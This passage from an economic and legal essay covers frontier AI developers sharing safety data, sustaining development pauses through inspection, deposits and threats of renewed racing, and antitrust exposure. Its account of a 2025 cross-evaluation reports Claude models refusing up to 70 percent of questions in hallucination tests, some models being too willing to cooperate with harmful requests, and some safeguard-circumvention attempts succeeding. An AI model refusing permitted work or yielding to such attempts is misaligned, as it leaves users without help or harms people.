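The fee is also harder to arrange among frontier developers than in a patent race, which has one prize and a clear winner. Developers compete for customers year after year, so they would have to replace the prize with something like a share of revenue from a particular model, and a court would have to work out how much the shared data contributed to that revenue. A fee of about half the prize is also far more than a company is likely to pay for test results.

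A fee that depends on winning would give both developers less reason to cut corners on safety. With a fee of 0.48, the leader gets 1 if it wins and 0.48 if the follower wins, while the follower gets 0.52 if it wins and nothing if it loses. For each of them, winning is now worth only 0.52 more than losing, about half the difference without the fee. Bhattacharya and colleagues worry that fees may discourage followers from developing the invention, but this would be partly a benefit where the danger comes from haste.

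The assumption that companies can hide knowledge but not invent it fits only some safety data. A developer can prove that an attack on a model's safeguards works by demonstrating it, and other developers can check a method by trying it on their own models. But a developer that reports finding no dangerous behavior may have used weak tests, or stopped testing when the results began to look bad. Its rivals can't treat such a report as hard evidence unless someone else chose the tests or can repeat them.

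Companies' willingness to share also changes during a race. Erkal and Minehart (2007), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, study projects with several steps, in which a company that completes a step can sell the result to its rival. If the follower would never drop out, the companies become less willing to share as the end approaches, because a lead then better predicts who will finish first. If the follower might drop out, they may become more willing, because early on the leader may refuse to share in the hope of driving its rival out. The largest AI developers have too much money behind them to give up easily, so the first pattern seems more likely for them, which is another reason for them to commit early to sharing.

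### Paying in data instead of money

Separate research covers companies that pool data to train machine-learning models. Many of the schemes in this work use no payments, because what a company gets back can depend on what it contributes.

This approach accounts for the cost of producing data, which the patent-race models mostly leave out. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) shows that if every participant receives the full benefit of the pooled data, almost none of them contribute any. Each participant collects data only as long as another data point is worth more to it than the point costs, and each additional point is worth less when the others have already supplied data. Safety tests are expensive too, so a rule that gives every developer all the results could lead them to run fewer tests.

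As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data the participant supplied. A central server can do this by training on only part of the pool or by adding noise. Nobody gets a worse model than it could have trained alone, so everyone is willing to join, and no money changes hands. If participants' costs are private, the server can still get them to report honestly, but it has to leave them some of the benefit. But these participants don't compete with each other, so none of them minds if the others' models improve.

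Competition makes some companies unwilling to exchange data even when the exchange is free. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, study when two companies would pool all their data without payments, assuming that each knows how much the other has. Companies share more readily when their products are less alike and when the learning task is harder, because extra data are then worth more. Their formula for companies that compete by choosing how much to produce rates product similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At a similarity of 0.8 and with an easy learning task, a company agrees to pool its data only if its rival holds at least 39 percent of the total. At a similarity of 0.4, the minimum is 31 percent.

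In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, when two companies can bargain over how much data to share, the smaller one always offers everything. The larger one offers nearly everything to a rival of similar size and almost nothing to a much smaller one. The leading AI developers sell very similar products, so a developer that is well ahead would probably share little under these terms. The model doesn't include a danger common to both companies, and such a danger would make sharing more attractive.

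Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, remove the commercial objection by returning just enough data to each company to leave the competition between them unchanged. Suppose a company with n data points closes a sale with a customer with probability n / (n + 100). One company has 300 points and succeeds 75 percent of the time, and the other has 100 and succeeds 50 percent of the time. Under the contract, both send their data to a central pool. The larger company receives all the data, which raises its success rate to 80 percent. The smaller one receives only about 14 additional points, which raises its rate to 53.3 percent. Both rates rise by the same proportion, so each company keeps the same share of customers.

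A company doesn't gain by hiding data under this contract if each additional data point is worth less than the one before. If the smaller company in the example declared only 50 of its 100 points, it would get back about 3 instead of 14. In tests on hotel-booking data, Colin-Mourre and colleagues found that the contract raised profits by 8 to 68 percent. A company could gain at most 0.04 percent by hiding data when the others were honest, and 1.4 percent when one other company was also hiding data. Companies can't declare data they don't have, because they must send whatever they declare to the pool.

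Both designs would be awkward for safety data because they encourage honesty by withholding information. A developer that contributes little may have the weakest safety work, and the others would benefit if it improved. Under the equal-gain contract, it would receive just enough to stay as far behind as before. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing urgent warnings freely and limiting only access to the more commercially useful methods according to what each company contributes.

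Companies may also corrupt what they share, which is worse than holding it back. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models participants who each benefit when their own estimate is accurate and their rivals' estimates are not. These participants often do best by adding so much noise to what they share that collaboration becomes useless, while keeping a clean version for themselves. An AI developer could similarly mislead rivals about which safety method had worked.

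Dorner and colleagues propose comparing participants' reports and using side payments to penalize suspected cheats. When everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average, so participants still want to join, but the payments need not sum to zero every time. For the simple task of estimating an average, the researchers replace payments with a server that sends noisier answers to participants it suspects of cheating. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) develops rules that reward truthful sharing while limiting the size of payments. In one application, the money comes from a buyer with a fixed budget, so the scheme is not self-financed. In another, contributors receive more of each other's data when their own submissions are better.

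Comparing developers' results with one another works less well when one developer is far ahead. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead has a mediator judge contributions against a validation set, which is data the contributors have never seen. Under the paper's conditions, a contributor can do no better than submit data that reflect what it truly knows. For safety results, a neutral evaluator with a secret set of tests could fill the mediator's role. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the evaluator can check the claim with attacks the developer couldn't have prepared for. Someone would have to pay the evaluator and keep the tests secret, but the developers wouldn't have to pay each other.

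### What developers have exchanged in practice

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so the other could complete the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

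Neither company could leave out bad results about its own models, because the other had chosen the tests and published what it found. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in its tests for false statements, and that some attempts to get around safeguards worked better on them than on o3 and o4-mini. A rival has a motive to exaggerate such flaws, but Anthropic also reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, which is some evidence that it was reporting honestly.

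The two companies traded access for access, so there were no payments to balance. Each gave up relatively little, because any customer could already use the models. The exercise did not cover unreleased models, which rivals know least about. Each company chose which of its own models the other could test with relaxed safeguards, and which of its findings about the other's models to publish. Two companies that expect to repeat the exercise might also go easy on each other, which a third tester with no models of its own would be less likely to do.

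The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed a broader agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The agreement can cover findings about unreleased models, so it is potentially more valuable than the cross-evaluation. But each member chooses what to report about itself, and the Forum's public description mentions no fee for disclosure, no audit and no penalty for leaving things out.

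In the patent-race model, a leader that receives no fee shares nothing. When the model includes a common danger, the leader shares whatever makes its rivals safer without making them much faster, even without a fee. The Forum's agreement is therefore most likely to produce reports about outside attackers and ways around safeguards, where members face a common threat and reveal little about their own progress. It is least likely to produce early reports that a member's unreleased model has a dangerous new ability. Rivals would learn from such a report how far ahead the member is, and they couldn't tell if the member withheld it.

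The Forum's members could make omissions easier to detect by registering each planned test with a neutral evaluator before they run it. The evaluator would know if a report was missing, and could repeat a few of the tests at random. A developer could still decline to register an embarrassing test or hide an entire model, but it could no longer share only the results it liked from the registered tests. The members would also need to know which results competition law lets them show each other and which only the evaluator may see.

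## Can the threat of renewed racing hold a pause together without payments?

The designs discussed so far assume that a signed agreement is binding. If no court will enforce it, the developers have to enforce it themselves, and the simplest penalty is to start racing again. A developer may keep to a pause because it expects cheating to set off a race that would leave it worse off. Nobody has to carry out the threat as long as everyone complies, and no money changes hands, so the budget balances automatically.

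### Keeping level with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when such a threat is enough for two firms. Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research has reached. Once either firm's capability does, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits.

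The first firm's profit rate is

π₁ = e^(α·A₁ − β·A₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two capabilities. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount the future at rate r. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g, exactly along the safety line.

Suppose the firms are level and on the line, and that above it disaster strikes at a constant rate λ, the hazard. For each unit of current profit, the two courses are worth

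pacing: 1 / (r − g·(α − β)), racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth both firms would get by racing together. This is the first of two cutoffs. If the hazard grows with the distance above the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from that line worth the same.

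The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival races whatever happens. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can still keep both of them out of danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety research. It gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by doing so, because its own progress slows and its rival's does not. Slowing down without its rival is worthwhile only if the hazard is above this level.

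In the paper's main example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half, so the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either can guarantee itself the racing value by going at full speed, whatever the other does. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Above 1, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, so pacing remains stable but racing at all times does not.

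An agreement without penalties could still be useful in the middle region, where each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to. A joint announcement may be enough to create that expectation.

A mild threat can sustain pacing. If one firm breaks ahead, the other races until it has caught up, and then both return to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a harsher rule, under which both race forever after any breach. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this rule sustains pacing in the same cases as the mild one. The mild rule has a practical advantage because, under the harsher rule, both firms would gain by forgiving a breach, so a firm could cheat expecting forgiveness.

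Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With g at 0.8 instead of 0.5, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, where developers previously had to race. Sharing safety methods may therefore make a pause easier to keep, provided the methods don't also speed up capabilities. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

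The firms also have to start close enough to the safety line. If they start above it, they have to stop completely until safety research catches up, and the danger continues in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms with equal progress prefer waiting to racing only if safety research will catch up within about 0.12 time units. The threat that keeps firms on the line may therefore fail to bring them back to it, which is a problem if frontier models are already well beyond what safety researchers can handle.

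In this model, firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, they would pace in more cases. But cooperation between very patient firms can be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that such firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Progress that rivals see late

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Suppose instead that a model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only when its developer deploys it, a fixed time L after building it. If one firm cheats, its rival notices nothing for L, and the rival's response takes another L to reach the market. By then the cheating firm has a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

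With a constant hazard and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] · e^(−(1.5 + λ)·L)

and pacing is worth 0.4. The longest lag that pacing can survive is the one at which B(L) equals 0.4.

| Hazard above the line | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Stable if progress is visible at once | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
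| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | racing | none |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | either | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | either | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | either | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | pacing | any |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the cheat's lead raises its profits 36 percent above what it would earn in a level race at the same frontier, just enough to offset the added danger. The time units are not calibrated to the calendar, so 0.61 does not correspond to any number of months, and comparing rows is more informative. Lowering the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, shortens the longest tolerable lag by 86 percent.

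Transparency about unreleased models therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. If firms see little danger, they race even under full transparency, and if they see a great deal, they can sustain pacing however long the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that when the danger is moderate, firms could gain from an embedded evaluator, such as the testing organization METR, that shortens the lag by tracking their internal progress. This wouldn't guarantee pacing, because racing is also stable at every level of danger whenever there is any lag.

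### When a rival might never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't start again. Neither firm can therefore threaten to resume, but stopping also has a larger reward, because the danger comes only from developing new models and ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point.

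This result weakens if there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the rival's lead grows and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes stable even between rational firms. In the paper's example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 time units.

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call the chance that the rival is rational "trust". In their model, when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops is too likely to find that its rival keeps racing. At intermediate levels, two rational firms can stop together, but neither would stop first, and racing forever is also stable. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first and wait for a rational rival to follow.

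With an average delay of two time units in the example, the boundaries between these zones are at trust levels of about 9 and 17 percent. If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the probability that two rational firms both race forever is at most 4 percent. Firms need so little trust in the example because it makes the extreme assumption that racing leads to disaster after one time unit on average, while discounting over that time is only 10 percent. Real developers would probably need much more trust.

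Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make a pause harder to achieve. Suppose trust is about 8 percent, and both firms are supposed to stop on an agreed date. Either could instead continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If that proof takes a long time to arrive, waiting for it is dangerous, and stopping on the date is better. If it arrives sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. In this example, stopping together works when the average delay is longer than 2.3 time units. When the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is shorter still, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

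In the pacing model, by contrast, earlier news always helps, because the news is that someone has cheated. Developers could avoid much of the trouble in *Racing to Ruin* by making their pause reversible. If a developer stops on the agreed date and later finds that its rival did not, it can go back to work, so it has less reason to wait for proof before stopping. But some steps, such as cancelling the construction of a data center, are hard to reverse.

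### How large the temptation is

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the gap that a threat of renewed racing would have to close, between the pace labs set when they race and the pace that maximizes their joint payoff. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The period of greatest danger runs from the first model that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if a common rule sets the jointly best pace. In the main scenario, which is only illustrative, the slower pace lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

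Each lab would gain by speeding up from the common pace. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided jointly. This falls to about 7 times if the full-speed risk is 25 percent. If one lab slows to the common pace alone, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

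The paper concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. But the labs in its model each choose one speed for the whole period, so none can respond when another breaks its pledge. The calculation shows how strong the temptation to break the pledge is when there is no threat of renewed racing, but it gives little evidence on whether such a threat could overcome that temptation.

### What the threat can't replace

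In both Fudenberg–Koh models, two firms have identical payoffs, and both know the payoffs and the hazard. Unlike a high-cost developer in the running example, neither firm has a cost to report or needs compensation.

That need also arises in the pacing model if the firms disagree about the danger. Suppose one firm believes that the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes that it is 0.4. The first thinks racing would be worth 14 percent less to it than pacing. The second thinks racing would be worth 4 percent more, so a threat to race doesn't deter it from leaving. The first could afford to pay the second to stay, but any firm can claim to see little danger in order to be paid, which brings back the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. The threat of renewed racing can therefore replace a court when all the developers already want the pause, but a developer that prefers to race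 would still need to be compensated.

Developers that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to compensate each other with favors. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, study two firms that repeatedly set prices, each privately learning its current costs. The firms would earn the most if the one with lower costs always supplied the market, but then each would claim to have low costs. They can prevent these false claims without payments if a firm that gives up sales today gets a larger market share later. If the firms value future profits enough, even if less than current profits, they can earn as much as a monopoly that knew both firms' costs.

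In the example of the two invented developers with costs of 3 and 8 billion dollars, the second would lose 2 billion in a pause. Instead of paying it, the first could promise to accept a later pause on terms that favor the second. If money earns 20 percent a year and the next pause is a year away, this favor has to be worth 2.4 billion. The first developer could then break its promise, but it would lose the benefit of all later pauses. Each efficient pause is worth an average of 1 billion to each developer, so an endless series of yearly pauses would be worth 5 billion. That is more than the 2.4 billion the first developer would save by breaking its promise, so it would keep its word.

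If the developers face such a decision only once every three years, the favor has to be worth about 3.5 billion, while all later pauses together are worth only 1.4 billion. The first developer would therefore break its promise, and the second would expect this and reject the deal. In this example, the promise is credible only if decisions come at least about every 20 months. Frontier companies plan new generations of models roughly that often, so it is uncertain whether a promise of a favor this large would be credible.

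Favors, like a deal that covers several pauses, work badly when the same developer is ahead every time. Athey and Bagwell's main result assumes that each firm's costs are drawn anew each period. In a 2008 paper, they let costs persist. With two possible cost levels, they found that firms can earn the full monopoly profit only if they are patient relative to how long their cost differences last. If costs never change, under fairly general conditions the best that patient firms can do is charge the same price and split the market equally. The equivalent for AI developers would be a pause on the same terms for all, whatever their costs.

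*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) keeps the payments but relies on the value of future cooperation, rather than a court, to enforce them. It extends the expected-externality mechanism to private information that changes over time, and the payments still sum to zero in every period. If the parties are patient enough, and their positions keep changing so that no advantage lasts forever, each prefers to make its payments and stay in the arrangement. This result requires private values and positions that change independently, and neither condition quite holds for AI developers.

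All these arrangements depend on each side seeing what the other does. In Athey and Bagwell's model, firms observe each other's prices, and in Athey and Segal's, the parties observe the decisions and payments. A developer able to train in secret during a pause could cheat in a way that neither model includes.

### Catching a secret advance in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much inspection a pause needs. It models two countries, but most of the analysis applies to companies as well. A leader and a follower that is six months behind both stop advancing their AI models and continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The leader has to discover the breach and restart within that time.

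In the baseline, each side gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A side that cheats without the other responding gets 3.2, and one that the other catches in time goes back to the race and gets 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

The required probability is this low because a country that is caught loses more than twice as much as a successful cheat gains. With 12 months to respond, inspections that took an average of 31 months to uncover an ongoing breach would be enough. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so this much inspection is enough only against a government that calculates as the model assumes. The two countries would need about six times as much inspection to keep the chance of a successful breach below 10 percent, which is more than they would be willing to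 pay for in the example.

The time available to detect a breach also shrinks, because countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, a follower that resumes after a year of pausing needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7 months. A rule requiring inspectors to find any breach within ten months would be adequate at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

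As the time shrinks, the countries need more inspection, until inspection costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the pause out from the start. If both sides also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The payoffs and the cost of inspection are assumptions, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the dates.

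AI companies are probably more evenly matched than the countries in the model, which makes a pause harder to sustain. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the assumed costs, inspection is affordable only if the response time is at least 6.9 months, so a pause between two such rivals would fail immediately.

Gan assumes that drawing level with the paused leader is valuable in itself. But in the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day still doesn't reach the most advanced systems first, because the leader restarts and overtakes it again. If only the final result matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. A company could profit from a temporary lead by selling a better product, if it could release the product without revealing how it was made.

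### What inspectors would look for

Gan describes the inspections that the AI Futures Project proposes for a pause between the United States and China. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training takes place in audited clusters. In a pause between companies, inspectors also have to check what the chips are doing, because a paused developer still runs a large share of its chips for customers and some for safety research.

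An agreement has to specify how large a hidden cluster it can tolerate, and that limit depends on how fast someone using the cluster could reach a dangerous capability. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. A developer that secretly kept 1 percent of its research chips running would advance at a tenth of its normal pace and gain more than a month's progress in a one-year pause. To limit secret progress to one month a year, inspectors would have to find clusters as small as 0.7 percent of the computing power the developer used for research before the pause. If the company's total computing power quadrupled over a year, the same cluster would make up a quarter of its earlier share and be easier to hide.

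The square root is an assumption, but the conclusion holds whenever a small part of a company's chips can do more than a proportionate share of its research. In that case, inspectors would benefit from getting reports from employees as well as monitoring chips. A secret training run needs engineers, and engineers at the top labs often move to competitors, so a reward for reporting a breach might detect more breaches per dollar than another audit.

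Inspection can itself be a reason to refuse a pause, as it was for the country that kept inspectors away from its weak point. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this is why arms control is rare, but the model doesn't count being inspected as a cost.

### How large a deposit would have to be

If the threat of renewed racing is too weak by itself, developers can add a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Suppose one of the invented developers has a cost of 3 billion dollars, so that a pause is worth 3 billion to it, and that secretly training through the pause would bring it another 4 billion. Let q be the probability that inspectors catch it in time. If they do, the developer loses its deposit, its secret gain and also the pause, because its rival starts racing again. It has no reason to cheat if the deposit is at least

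4 · (1 − q) / q − 3

billion dollars. The table compares this with the deposit needed if the rival keeps pausing after a breach and the cheat merely has to stop.

| Probability of catching a cheat | Deposit if the rival keeps pausing (billions) | Deposit if the rival races again (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.3 | none |
| 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 25% | 12 | 9 |
| 10% | 36 | 33 |

The threat of renewed racing reduces the required deposit by 3 billion, which is what the pause is worth to this developer. The threat makes the deposit unnecessary if inspectors catch at least 57 percent of cheats, but replaces little of it if they catch only 10 percent. Improving detection from 10 to 25 percent lowers the deposit by 24 billion, so developers have good reason to spend money on inspection first.

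Deposits have to be larger for a developer that gains little from the pause. Suppose a developer with a cost of 8 billion receives 2.5 billion in compensation, so that the pause is worth only half a billion to it. It also has more progress to protect, so assume secret training would bring it 8 billion. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, it has to deposit 23.5 billion instead of 9 billion. Even this assumes it receives its compensation at the end of the pause. If its rival paid in advance, the developer would be 2 billion better off if the pause collapsed than if it held, so the threat of racing would encourage it to cheat.

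The developers don't know each other's costs, so they would have to set the deposit high enough to deter the one with the most to gain from cheating. An honest developer gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. If it could earn 20 percent a year on its own projects and the account pays 4 percent, a deposit of 9 billion held for one year costs it 1.4 billion, nearly half of what the pause is worth to the developer in the table. The developer that gains only half a billion from the pause would need a larger deposit, which would cost it 3.8 billion, so it would refuse to sign. False alarms add to the cost, because a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing 9 billion is an expected loss of 450 million.

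As long as no developer cheats or is wrongly found to have cheated, each gets its deposit back, so the scheme needs no outside money. If a forfeited deposit went to the rival, payments would also balance after a breach, but the rival could then gain billions by making an accusation. It would be safer to have independent inspectors decide whether a breach occurred, and to give the money to someone who has no influence over them.

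## Would competition law allow such payments and exchanges?

A court might refuse to enforce the developers' deal and also punish them for making it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and rivals that agree to hold back, pay each other to do so and compare their private costs look much like a cartel. Some of the theory was written about cartels, and several of the stamp dealers pleaded guilty to crimes.

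Penalties have risen since then. Individuals now face up to ten years in prison, companies face fines of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

### How a court would classify a pause

The Supreme Court reads the Sherman Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints of trade. It treats some agreements between competitors as unreasonable *per se*, or automatically, including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output. A plaintiff challenging one of these agreements only has to prove that it exists, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, comparing how much they harm competition with how much they help it.

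The law firm Holland & Knight expects this choice to decide the outcome for a pacing agreement. If a court sees the agreement as a bare promise to produce less, a safety argument is unlikely to save it. The firm adds that wording matters, because a pledge to slow down together looks much worse than a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

It is debatable whether a pause in training limits "output", because the developers would keep selling their existing models and hold back the next generation. Courts hesitate to apply the automatic rule to arrangements they have little experience with, so a judge might well choose the rule of reason.

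Even then, developers would find it hard to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good and that exceptions are up to Congress. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held the boycott automatically illegal.

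The developers' best argument is the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, which exempts a restriction from the automatic rule if it serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. Two companies that jointly test a model, for example, could probably agree not to release it until the tests are finished. The French technology site Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. He argues that such agreements increase output, presumably because a catastrophe would destroy much of the market. On this argument, safety benefits competition, and benefits to competition are the only kind a court may count under *Professional Engineers*. But this is one lawyer's opinion, posted on LinkedIn, and it stretches the doctrine, because the pause is the main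 purpose of the agreements discussed here and does not serve some other project.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the same site that the labs had left themselves few options by talking about a slowdown. He said they could have presented their cooperation as joint work on safety protocols that would result in later releases.

### What the safe harbors cover

The U.S. National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge such ventures by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in time can owe only actual damages, not triple. The Act also protects organizations that develop standards.

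The act would help developers that build safety tests together. However, its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a partner's research outside the venture, as a pause would. It also excludes exchanges of information on costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need, and most of the payment formulas depend on reports of costs. The act therefore covers little of what this design requires.

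Companies also used to have official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, dating from 2000, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew them in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies began a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had issued nothing by July. In November, antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance.

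The withdrawal of the old guidelines matters less for a pause than for joint research. Under those guidelines, the agencies generally did not challenge collaborations with up to 20 percent of a market, or research collaborations that faced at least three independent rivals. But these safe zones never covered agreements that were automatically illegal, and a pause by every leading developer would leave few or no independent rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics has proposed to the agencies a limit of 25 percent for research collaborations, but the leading AI companies together would probably exceed it.

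### From test methods to side payments

The table ranks the parts of a possible deal by legal risk in the United States. No court has yet ruled on any of them in a case involving AI developers, so the entries are based on analogies to older law.

| What the developers do | Likely test | Risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Rule of reason | Low | Statute on joint research |
| Share results through a third party | Rule of reason | Low to moderate | Case law on information exchange |
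| Adopt a common safety standard | Rule of reason | Moderate | Case law on industry standards |
| Pause together | Disputed | High | Case law on output limits; commentators disagree on whether it fits |
| Pay each other to pause | Probably automatic illegality | Highest | Case law on paying a rival to stay out of a market |

Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States Gypsum* (1978), but it becomes risky when a few large rivals share information that helps them coordinate. Reports about outside attackers and security flaws are the safest to share. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Even so, AI Central cites an argument in ProMarket that Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic gives selected companies its Mythos model to find security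 flaws, could violate section 1.

An intermediary lowers the risk but can't remove it. Until 2023 the agencies tolerated surveys in which a third party collected data at least three months old from five or more companies and published only combined figures. Three or four frontier developers would have been too few, and old figures are little help in deciding whether to pause. An evaluator that tells the group only "pause" or "race" reveals much less than a survey would, but a court would also look at how the companies use the answer.

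A different worry is that whoever writes a common safety standard can use it to shut others out. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its code, and the Supreme Court upheld their liability. AI Central points out that a company helping to set a capability threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. A standard set through an open procedure, run by people without a stake in the result, would be easier to defend.

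Side payments are the hardest part of the agreement to defend. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), one bar exam course provider withdrew from Georgia, and the other paid it $100 per student and a share of revenue. The Supreme Court held this automatically illegal. The developers' best precedent is probably *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), in which a drug company had paid makers of generic versions to delay their products. The Court applied the rule of reason, but largely because a patent might have kept the generics off the market anyway. It also treated a large, unexplained payment as a sign of harm to competition. AI developers have no such patent, and they would be paying a rival not to advance.

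### When the protective technology is what rivals hold back

In July 2021 the European Commission punished rivals for an agreement about a safety technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly from 2009 to 2014 to discuss how diesel cars clean their exhaust. The cars inject a fluid called AdBlue, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides, and a larger tank allows more thorough cleaning between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges. They also exchanged enough information to be confident that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

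The Commission treated the agreement as a violation in itself, so it did not have to prove the agreement's effects. It fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros in total. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, avoided a fine of about 727 million euros. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation it did not object to, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint software for dosing the fluid.

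The United States had a similar case in 1969, when the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled without a trial.

A pause differs from these cases because developers would hold back the product that creates the danger, whereas the carmakers held back the protection. But a safety agreement can easily restrict both. If developers agree to run certain tests before release, they set a minimum. If they also agree that nobody will run more, perhaps to avoid duplicating expensive work, they are close to what the carmakers did. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, told Clubic that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could expose the labs to a charge of agreeing not to improve quality. The contract should therefore say that every signatory may do more than the standard requires.

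### The suit of September 2026

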